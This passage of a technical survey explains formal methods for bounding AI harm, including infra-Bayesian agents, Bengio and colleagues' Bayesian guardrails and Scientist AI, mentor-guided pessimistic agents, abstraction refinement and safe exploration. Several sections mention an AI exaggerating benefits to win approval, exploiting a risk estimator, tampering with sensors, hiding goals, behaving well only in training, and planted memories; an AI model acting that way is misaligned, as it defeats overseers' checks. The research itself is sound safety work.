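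Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording, for each member of the set, the value the agent would have obtained in the cases that an observation rules out. Aryal and colleagues describe how this keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan.

To apply this to the machine, score a harmless run as 1, a harmful run as 0 and leaving the machine off as 0.9. Suppose the agent would have run the machine had the light been off. With the light on, its two options have these values:

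| Choice when the light is on | Normal wiring | Reversed wiring | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Leave it off | 0.9999 | 0.8991 | 0.8991 |

With normal wiring, the light comes on only one time in a thousand, so nearly all of the value comes from the other 999 cases. With reversed wiring, the light is almost always on, so leaving the machine off whenever the light is on means almost never using it. The agent therefore runs the machine when the light is on, as it would have planned to before seeing the light. But the 0.1% guarantee covers the whole policy and gives someone standing next to the machine no assurance about a particular run.

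### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

An agent also has to find out which partial hypothesis is true. Kosoy studied this problem with a game that Kosoy and Pathak call robust bandits in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. In each round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome and collects a reward.

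Let *V* be the best average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Over *T* rounds, the learner's regret is *TV* minus its expected total reward. This standard is lenient because it compares the learner with a worst-case guarantee, not with the best choice for what the adversary actually did.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved that for a large class of these games a learner can keep its regret over *T* rounds roughly proportional to √*T*. If the regret were exactly √*T*, the average shortfall per round would be 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. But nobody had shown that a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time.

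Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learner for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear and both the options and the outcomes form balls. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of options and average outcomes it predicts. It uses this ellipsoid to pick the option with the best score, then repeats that option until the average outcome differs too much from its prediction. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*, so the learner spends most rounds on options that perform about as well as it predicted. In their AI-use disclosure, Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving their bound from about *T*^(2/3) to about √*T*. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

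They also show that small generalizations make the problem NP-hard. One of these replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Finding the best option is then hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore does not need a complete and true description of the world, because a hypothesis only has to be right about what it covers. The list must still contain a partial hypothesis that is both true and informative. If the true hypothesis allows any outcome for every useful action, *V* is the value of doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing forever has no regret, and the dose of 0 in the drug example would count as perfect learning.

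A regret bound is also a weak safety guarantee when single mistakes are serious. The efficient learner is optimistic, so it tries options before confirming that they are good. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could mean 1,000 complete failures. An advertiser could accept that many failures, but a laboratory handling dangerous viruses could not. Each round in these games also starts afresh, whereas some real mistakes rule out any further attempts.

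### The cost of caution in a small experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on problems with two options. In one test, the first option gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Because the probabilities may change at every step, the agent always picks the second option, however often the first gives a reward. This guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and is the right choice against an adversary. But if the probabilities were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would average 0.3 less per step than if it always picked the first option.

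Another test included a trap: one option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the first option also had some chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one and planned for the worst.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
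|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knew the true world. The cautious agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right expectations, and far better than one with badly wrong expectations. It still had some catastrophes because at first it didn't know which option was the trap.

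In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian agent's. The two options differ by 0.4 points per step, so a regret of 39.6 means choosing the worse one 99 times. The cautious agent avoided the 1.5% chance of catastrophe that the Bayesian agent faced. If each affected run had one catastrophe, the Bayesian agent lost an average of 15 points per run to catastrophes, less than the cautious agent gave up in a typical run. Caution would have been worthwhile if a catastrophe had meant losing 10,000 points. The experiment has only a few hypotheses and no sequence of changing states, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it would be for a real system.

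### Worst case or worst regret

Infra-Bayesian agents use the maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case. Dalrymple's thesis refers readers to a different rule, minimax weighted expected regret, which Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed in 2012. An action's regret is how much worse it does than the best available action under the same distribution.

Suppose a drug is either safe or toxic. Giving it is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is toxic, and withholding it is worth 0 either way. The maximin choice is to withhold the drug. Minimizing the largest possible regret leads to the same choice, because that regret is 100 for giving the drug and 10 for withholding it.

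Halpern and Leung also attach a weight to each distribution. If the agent starts out ignorant, both weights are 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that distribution gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Suppose a test gives a result that is 50 times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is toxic. The weight on "toxic" falls to 0.02, and the weighted regret of giving the drug falls from 100 to 2. The regret of withholding it is still 10, so the agent now gives the drug. A maximin agent with the same two possibilities would still refuse, because "toxic" remains in the set however unlikely it has become. The weights therefore avoid belief inertia without requiring a prior probability.

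However, minimizing regret doesn't limit harm. If the drug were worth 10,000 when safe, the largest regret of withholding it would be 10,000, and the agent would give it without testing it first. An AI could therefore get its plan approved by exaggerating the benefits. A limit on the upper probability of harm doesn't depend on benefits, so exaggerating them wouldn't help the plan get approved. A system could combine the two by using the harm limit to decide which actions are permitted and weighted regret to choose among them.

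### Harm compared with doing nothing

A limit on the total probability of harm can fail because of dangers the AI has nothing to do with. Suppose a hospital stands where the chance of a damaging earthquake during the year is between 0 and 5%. If the specification allows a 1% chance of injury, the verifier can't certify any plan for running the hospital, even one that leaves everything as it is.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that avoids this. It limits the probability that the AI's controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing and the unknowns had resolved the same way. An earthquake that injures the same people in both cases then doesn't count. The verifier has to assume the same earthquake in both cases. If it compared the worst earthquake under the AI's plan with no earthquake under inaction, the 5% would return, through the same kind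 of error as in the drug-dose interval calculation.

This comparison adds another source of looseness, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Suppose 3% of patients on a ward die under current care, and a large trial shows that 1% die under the AI's treatment plan. That 1% may all be patients who would have died anyway, so that the plan harms nobody by this definition, or they may all be patients who would have lived, so that it kills 1% of patients. No trial can distinguish these cases. If the limit on harm is 0.5%, the verifier has to reject the plan even though it reduces deaths by two-thirds. To certify it, the makers would need a model of how the treatment works that shows which patients it could hurt.

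Measuring harm against inaction can also be too permissive. If an AI is driving a car that is heading for a wall, doing nothing means hitting the wall. An AI that steered into the same wall and injured the same passenger would therefore have caused no harm by this measure. If an AI already runs a power grid, doing nothing might mean a blackout, so the measure would excuse almost any harm to the people the blackout would have hurt. The makers could use the existing human operators as the baseline instead, but then the world model has to include what those operators would have done.

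## Bounding harm with a Bayesian predictor

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the chance that a rule like Alpha Cut, which drops implausible theories, will drop the true one. They want a guardrail that checks each action while the AI is running and rejects it if the probability of harm may be too high.

The guardrail has a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything the AI may observe and for whether an action does harm. It assigns each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem to get a posterior probability. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm given by any theory is a safe bound, like the upper probability of a credal set, but a single theory that gives every action a high probability of harm could then block them all, however badly it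 fits the data. Bengio and his co-authors therefore consider only theories that remain plausible given the data.

### Independent data

Their first result makes these assumptions:

- The theories are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two make the same predictions.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior probability above zero.
- The observations are independent draws from a single distribution, which the true theory describes.

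The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1, so after enough observations it is always the most probable theory. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory assigns to the action. It selects the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound.

In the proof, if the guardrail picks a false theory, the product of that theory's posterior and its probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. The false theory's posterior is lower, so its probability of harm must be higher.

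This guarantee is only asymptotic, because nobody knows how many observations it takes for the true theory to become more probable than its rivals. The number depends on how different the theories are. If the true harm rate is 1% and a rival theory with the same prior puts it at 2%, it typically takes about 2,200 observations before the true theory is a thousand times as probable.

If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the posterior probability of each theory rises close to 1 and falls again infinitely many times.

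### When actions change the data

An AI's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. The second result allows for this by having each theory predict whole sequences of observations. It still requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one and gives it a nonzero prior probability.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, a number that never rises on average. If this number were a share price, nobody could expect to profit from buying the share. But if it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that price. The chance is therefore at most 5%, so the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ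 times its prior, however long the AI runs.

The simplest harm bound that follows from this divides the same highest product by δ times the true theory's prior. If that prior is 1% and δ = 5%, the product is multiplied by 2,000. A theory with a posterior of 0.1% that gives a 50% chance of harm then raises the bound to 1, which makes it vacuous.

A better bound uses a plausibility threshold, α. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time, from the first observation onward.

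To choose α, the designers need a lower limit on the prior of the true theory, which they can't identify. If the prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, α then has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so the guardrail has to keep extremely improbable theories.

### One alarming theory at two thresholds

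Suppose an AI that runs a waterworks proposes a new disinfectant, and the guardrail rejects any action whose harm bound is above 1%. It has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior as a share of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless at this dose | 90% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Slight irritant | 8% | 0.5% | 0.082 |
| Reacts with old pipes | 2% | 40% | 0.02 |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the pipe theory and gets a bound of 0.5%, so the AI may use the disinfectant. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps the pipe theory, gets a bound of 40% and blocks the action. The rule for independent data also blocks it, because the pipe theory has the highest product. A guardrail that averages over the theories gets a 0.93% probability of harm and narrowly allows the action.

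If the three theories have equal priors, α = 0.01 gives about 97% confidence that the bound holds, while α = 0.05 gives only about 85%.

If each theory is true as often as its posterior implies, blocking the action in 1,000 different decisions with these same numbers prevents about nine harmful outcomes, eight of them among the 20 cases where the alarming theory is true. But it also blocks 980 actions whose real risk was within the limit. That would be worthwhile if the harm were a poisoned town, but not if it were a mild rash. The threshold α doesn't account for the severity of the harm, because it depends only on how plausible the theories are.

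More evidence would help with either threshold. Suppose a laboratory test on old pipe gives a result that is ten times as likely under the other two theories as under the pipe theory. The pipe theory's posterior then falls to 0.2%, and the guardrail allows the disinfectant even with α = 0.01.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each reward is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends.

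The researchers set the limit at the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, at several limits on the probability of harm.

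| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost none at low harm limits, many at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages over the posterior | None at low harm limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Threshold, α near 1 | Frequent | High, until early explosions reduce it |
| Threshold, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
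| Rule for independent data | Few | Low, as with α near 0 |

At intermediate values of α, the threshold guardrail performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging. Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a limit of 10%, because the limit applies to each pull. Over 25 pulls with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

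The setup also lets us calculate how much is lost to caution on the first pull. The explosion limit is about 4.1. With a very low α, the guardrail keeps all 1,024 theories, including one in which every feature adds to the reward. The table compares three guardrails with a harm limit of 10%.

| Guardrail | Arms allowed | Share of the acceptable arms allowed | Share of allowed arms that are really too risky |
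|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Averages over the theories | 38% | 57% | 21% |
| Uses the worst of all theories | 5% | 10% | 0% |

The worst-case guardrail makes no mistakes on this pull, but it certifies only a tenth of the acceptable arms. In 57% of episodes it would reject all ten arms and end the episode before the first pull. The arms it allows have at most two features each, so pulling them reveals little about the other arms. The doctor in the drug example had the same problem when the only certified dose was 0.

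In this experiment, α has to be below about 0.00005 for the theorem's guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, and the theorem guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the most cautious version of the guardrail.

The researchers also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, this happened considerably more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less.

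### An agent that asks a mentor

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. As a possible remedy, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

The agent in that paper maximizes reward. It takes its most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, and finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Before acting, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action instead if this estimate exceeds the plan's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the plan's worst-case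 reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers never defined the event or thought of it. The proof uses a copy of the true world-model, changed only so that all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy fits the data exactly as well as the true model, so its probability remains a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the copy into account. Its worst-case estimate of the reward from causing the event is then zero, so it does something else or asks the mentor.

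The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime and holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the prior of the true model. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, 99% confidence requires β = 0.9999999. An initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise *w*. If *w* reaches 50%, β = 0.999995 is enough for the same confidence.

The proof does not depend on the event being bad, so it also applies to the first use of a new vaccine. For every harmless new event that is simple enough to describe, there is a theory that predicts disaster and that no past observation contradicts. The mentor can refute that theory by causing the event first, because a single reward above zero afterward would contradict it.

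An agent that learns this way can still do better than its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice as much reward as the other, and the agent learns to prefer the better one. The agent uses actions that the mentor has already tried, which may be enough for running a factory but not for inventing a new kind of medicine.

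Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance at least catches up with the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Both results are asymptotic, so neither limits how much work the mentor has to do first. According to the paper, nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments. Computing the agent's decisions is also impractical except with very simple world-models.

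The safety theorem relies on the mentor not causing the catastrophe. A human mentor might cause it by accident, especially if the damage only appears years later.

### Caution over a million models

One critic in the forum discussion of the GSAI paper asked how an AI that is conservative over a million models would ever do anything. The same critic doubted that the Bayesian method adds much, because developers can already train several neural networks for the same task (an ensemble) and be careful when the networks disagree. If the Bayesian prior favours the same theories as ordinary training does, samples from the posterior will probably share the ensemble's mistakes. If another prior is better, the critic saw no reason developers couldn't adjust ordinary training to match it.

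Skalse, who co-wrote the GSAI paper, replied that neural networks are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations because they settle on one pattern when several fit the data. For example, a network trained to tell types of tank apart may instead learn to tell night from day. He accepted that a Bayesian learner would eventually behave much like a large ensemble with the same prior. But he thought the Bayesian learner might need less computation and be easier to prove theorems about.

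His answer about the million models was that theories can differ in most details and still agree on the fact that matters. If someone picks a building at random, any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door.

This works for a guardrail that averages over theories, but the worst-case bound needs all the theories the guardrail keeps to agree. Suppose there are a million equally likely floor plans and one has no door. The average probability of a door is 99.9999%. But for 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail keeps all the plans and its worst case is a building without a door. Grouping the plans into two theories, "door" and "no door", would solve the problem, because the guardrail could then safely use a much larger α and drop the "no door" theory. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for such partial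 theories as another open problem.

The number of models matters less than the critic's question implies. In the earlier example, where the true harm rate is 1% and the rate under a rival theory is 2%, excluding the rival with 95% confidence typically takes about 1,300 observations if there are three equally likely theories, and about 5,400 if there are a million. The models that stop an AI from acting are the ones that fit all the data and disagree only about an action nobody has tried, and a single such model is enough to stop it.

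A few samples from the posterior won't reliably include such a theory. In the waterworks example, five samples would miss the pipe theory 90% of the time, and it would take about 149 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The guardrail therefore has to search for alarming theories. Bengio and his co-authors say this search is much harder than approximating the posterior.

One of their examples shows why that search can be worthwhile. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two. An AI that tampers with the sensors would do harm according to the first theory but not the second. A guardrail that keeps both theories and treats tampering as harm can block the first attempt, even if the second theory is more probable.

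### Scientist AI and what its guarantees cover

Bengio has since built a research programme around a predictor with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this predictor Scientist AI and proposes using it to block another AI's actions if they exceed a harm threshold. The paper says more research is needed to find out whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the other AI hides its goals. In June 2025 Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

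*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives LawZero's fullest safety argument so far. It proposes training the predictor on records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

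In this design, the predictor approximates the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories, and the guardrail uses that instead of the most alarming plausible theory. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with withholding it. Averaging should make the system much less cautious, but in the waterworks example it also lets the disinfectant through.

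A limit on how much an action can multiply the odds of harm may block a low-risk action and allow a much riskier one. Raising the probability of harm from one in a billion to ten in a billion multiplies the odds by ten, while raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies them by nine. A limit between nine and ten would block the first action and allow the second, so the system would also need a limit on the absolute risk.

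The accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite amounts of either to later work. If the predictor converges to the posterior, as the paper assumes, the share of questions on which it makes confident mistakes falls to zero as training continues. An example of such a mistake is estimating the probability of harm at below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the corresponding claim that users can trust the system when it is highly confident, although it may withhold knowledge.

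Some mistakes on rare questions may remain after any finite amount of training. The 2024 paper had already warned that an agent might find and exploit such mistakes in the risk estimator.

The safety theorem applies at every step of training, not only in the limit. It caps the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor at *R* × *C*. To define *R*, the paper groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

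These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such errors. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the chance of a dangerous system extremely small under clearly stated conditions.

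The theorem is about hidden goals and doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data. It measures danger against the posterior instead of the real world, so it doesn't establish that the posterior captures every hazard. The paper still requires the predictor's possible theories to include a correct model of the world. It argues that this is reasonable because the theories can be programs of any length, but a very long correct program would start with a tiny prior.

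LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. In work listed on its research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues altered the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence of a text. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of alteration. Developers use one kind in training and sometimes use the other when running a finished model, so the researchers discuss whether a model could tell that it is in training. A model that could tell might behave well only during training.

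The Scientist AI design avoids starting from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting one as an experiment to compare safety and accuracy. The experiment could also measure how often the guardrail withholds a harmless answer, which the safety theorem does not limit.

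## Refining the world model only where the bound is too loose

In the waterworks example, the guardrail blocked a disinfectant because of one theory about old pipes, and one laboratory test on old pipe unblocked it. Studying anything else about the water would have made no difference. Researchers who verify computer systems use a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to find such decisive details automatically. It starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where a proof fails without it.

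### The refinement loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the method for hardware designs. Their coarse model groups the system's real states into classes. It allows a step from one class to another if any state in the first class has a real step to any state in the second, so it is a sound over-approximation. The verifier then works in a loop:

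1. Check the specification on the coarse model. If it holds there, it also holds for the real system, and the verifier stops.
2. If it fails, take the counterexample, which is a path through the classes that breaks the specification.
3. Test whether the real system can follow that path. If so, report a real error and stop.
4. If not, split a class so that the false path disappears, and return to step 1.

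For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the coarse model puts green and yellow into one class, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The model then allows the light to stay on "go" forever, and the verifier can't prove that it always returns to red. Splitting "go" into its two colours removes the false path.

For larger systems, the third step takes some calculation. In an example from the paper, a system has 12 states in four classes of three, and the counterexample passes through the classes in order. The verifier starts from states 1, 2 and 3 and computes which states the real system can reach in each later class. It can reach 4, 5 and 6 in the second class but only 9 in the third, and no step leads from 9 to the fourth class. The false path appeared because the third class also contains state 7, which the system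 never reaches but which has a step to the fourth class. The verifier therefore puts 7 and 9 into separate classes.

Finding the split that adds the fewest classes is NP-hard, so Clarke and his co-authors use a fast method that may add more than necessary. The loop always ends for the specifications they cover, because the system has finitely many states and a class with only one state can't be split.

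They tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia chip. Its engineers had already cut the chip's description by hand from 61,500 lines to about 10,600, but two leading verification tools could not handle even the shorter version. The new tool simplified 144 of about 350 variables, refined its model three times and found a previously unknown bug. On a public benchmark, a PCI bus, it cut the total checking time from 2,343 seconds to 546.

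### What targeted splitting saves

Splitting only the cells that produce false counterexamples keeps the model small. Each split adds one cell, so a verifier that starts with 1,000 cells and removes a hundred false counterexamples, with one split each, ends up with 1,100. Refining the whole model adds far more. With six variables, halving every cell along every axis multiplies the number of cells by 64, so 1,000 cells become 64,000 after one round and 262 million after three.

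The targeted method saves less when more parts of the model matter to the proof. If almost every cell lies on some false counterexample, the method still produces a fine grid, but after many more checks. One round may also achieve little. According to *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026), a refinement that removes every false path of one length can leave false paths of other lengths for later rounds.

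Probabilistic systems are harder to refine, because many paths that each contribute a little can together exceed a limit on the total probability of harm. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) finds that the verifier must then split several classes at once.

### Which measurements a proof needs

A hardware verifier can test a counterexample against the full design, but the makers of a world model have no full design of the world, so they have to test counterexamples by observation.

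In the drug example, where *k* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, the verifier rejects a dose of 5. Every counterexample has *k* above 2.4, because 5 × 2.4 = 12, which is the limit. The doctor therefore only has to find out whether *k* is above 2.4, and can do so with the certified dose of 3.

Suppose the true effect of that dose is 3 and the instrument may be wrong by up to *E*. The reading could be as high as 3 + *E*, and the doctor would then have to allow for a real effect of up to 3 + 2*E*. *k* stays at or below 2.4 as long as *E* is at most 2.1, so even an instrument with an error of 70% is good enough. A dose of 10 requires *k* to be at most 1.2, which means an error of at most 0.3.

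If the errors are random and independent, the doctor can reduce the margin by averaging several readings, but halving it takes four times as many readings. If one reading has a margin of 2.1, the doctor needs one reading to certify a dose of 5 and 49 to certify a dose of 10. When a dose of 5 is enough to treat the patient, the other 48 readings are unnecessary. If a reading instead puts the whole range for *k* above 2.4, the counterexample is real and the doctor can also stop taking readings.

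A doctor who recalculates after every reading and stops at the first favourable result needs wider margins, because each check is another chance to be misled.

The same reasoning applies to interval Markov models, which give each possible next state a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose a robot's plan has two risky steps. The first has succeeded in all 300 trials and the second in all 3,000. With 95% confidence for each, their failure rates are at most about 1% and 0.1%, so the plan's risk is at most 1.1%. Another 300 successful trials of the first step would lower this limit to 0.6%, while another 3,000 of the second would only lower it to 1.05%. Engineers can calculate this before running the extra trials. Doubling a step's trials halves the limit on its failure rate because no failures have occurred. For a failure rate well above zero, halving the uncertainty takes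 about four times the data.

### Learning from plans that worked

Some methods start with no model of the AI's actions at all. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider a planner that doesn't know what its actions do and must never fail. It has only a record of plans that succeeded, perhaps because a person carried them out. The planner follows two rules:

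- Use an action only if every condition that held each time it worked before holds again.
- Expect the action to make the changes that it made in the records.

Suppose the only record shows a lorry driving from A to B, picking up a parcel there and taking it to C. The planner will then send the lorry from A to B only when the parcel is at B. Once a second record shows the same drive with the parcel somewhere else, the planner drops that condition.

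Every plan it produces will work, but it may find no plan for a problem that has a solution. With no records, it has no actions. Stern and Juba prove that the planner will probably be useful if the number of recorded plans is at least

(2 ln *d*) × (*A*/ε) × (*V* + log₂(2*A*/δ)),

where *A* is the number of actions, *V* is the number of variables and *d* is the largest number of values that a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then solves all but a share ε of the solvable problems, provided that they come from the same source as the records. For one lorry, one parcel and three places, there are 12 actions and two variables, and *d* is 4. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 7,300 plans.

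*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) lowers this to 324 in a nearly identical example by learning one general rule for loading a parcel at any place. Three suitable plans are enough to learn the complete model, so the formula for how much data the planner needs is itself a conservative bound.

Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, extend the method to quantities, such as the number of workers on a farm. With *n* variables, their first algorithm needed examples of an action succeeding in at least *n* + 1 sufficiently different states before it could use the action at all. An improved version can use an action in some states after a single success, and they prove that no safe learner can work with less data.

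More data doesn't always make a safe model more useful. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024), which uses a standard language for describing planning problems, tests actions whose effects depend on the circumstances, such as a lift that lets out only the passengers who have reached their floor. In the simplest domain, one recorded plan was enough to solve every test problem. In two others, the share of problems solved rose steadily with the number of records. But in a fourth it fell, and in a fifth, 59% of the problems remained unsolved because planning took too much computing power. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its planner solved some tasks with a minimal list of conditions for each action, but ran out of time on the same tasks with a safe over-approximation.

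### Exploring from a safe starting point

Stern and Juba's planner never experiments, while the SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, experiments only with settings it can already show to be safe with high probability.

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including untested ones, with narrower margins near settings it has tried. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adapts SafeOpt to tune robots under several safety limits at once. The algorithm starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe. It then repeatedly tests the safe setting whose performance is most uncertain and uses the result to expand the safe set.

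Suppose a safety score must stay above zero, and engineers know that it changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in a setting. If a test measures a score of 4, give or take 1, the true score is at least 3, so every setting less than 1.5 units from the tested one is safe. The next test can be near the edge of that range. But if the engineers underestimate how fast the score can change, the algorithm may try a dangerous setting.

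*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that optimizers that ignore safety limits often break them in practice. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) argues that uncertainty is only an indirect guide to where to test. Its algorithm chooses the measurement that should reveal the most about which settings are safe, much as the doctor asks only whether *k* is above 2.4.

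These methods can explore only what they can reach safely. According to *GoSafe* (2021), SafeOpt is guaranteed to find only the best setting connected to the initial safe set. If settings from 0 to 2 and from 5 to 9 are safe, and 7 is the best, an algorithm that starts at 1 will never find it, because it would have to test the dangerous settings in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires a robot to know a safe way back before it visits a new place. A rover would stay out of a crater that it might not be able to leave, even if there were no danger inside.

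### Checking before acting with SafeCommit

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies refinement to AI agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or forged. In one example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a colleague. Its memory gives a folder and an address, but the folder may since have become shared storage, and an attacker may have planted the address.

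SafeCommit lists possible worlds that differ in such facts and discards the implausible ones. It sets the cutoff from past cases, so that the true world stays on the list at least 95% of the time. The agent may act only if the action is safe in every world that remains. Otherwise, SafeCommit looks for an easy check, such as reading who owns the folder, that would remove the worlds blocking the action. If no check is worthwhile, the agent waits, asks a person or gives up.

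Akewar and Ranjan compared this with simpler rules in a simulator.

| Rule | Tasks completed | Unsafe actions | No action taken | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Take no action if the evidence conflicts | 48.1% | 19.2% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Make up to one random check, then act | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 44.7% | 2.5% | 52.8% | 0 |
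| SafeCommit | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.55 |

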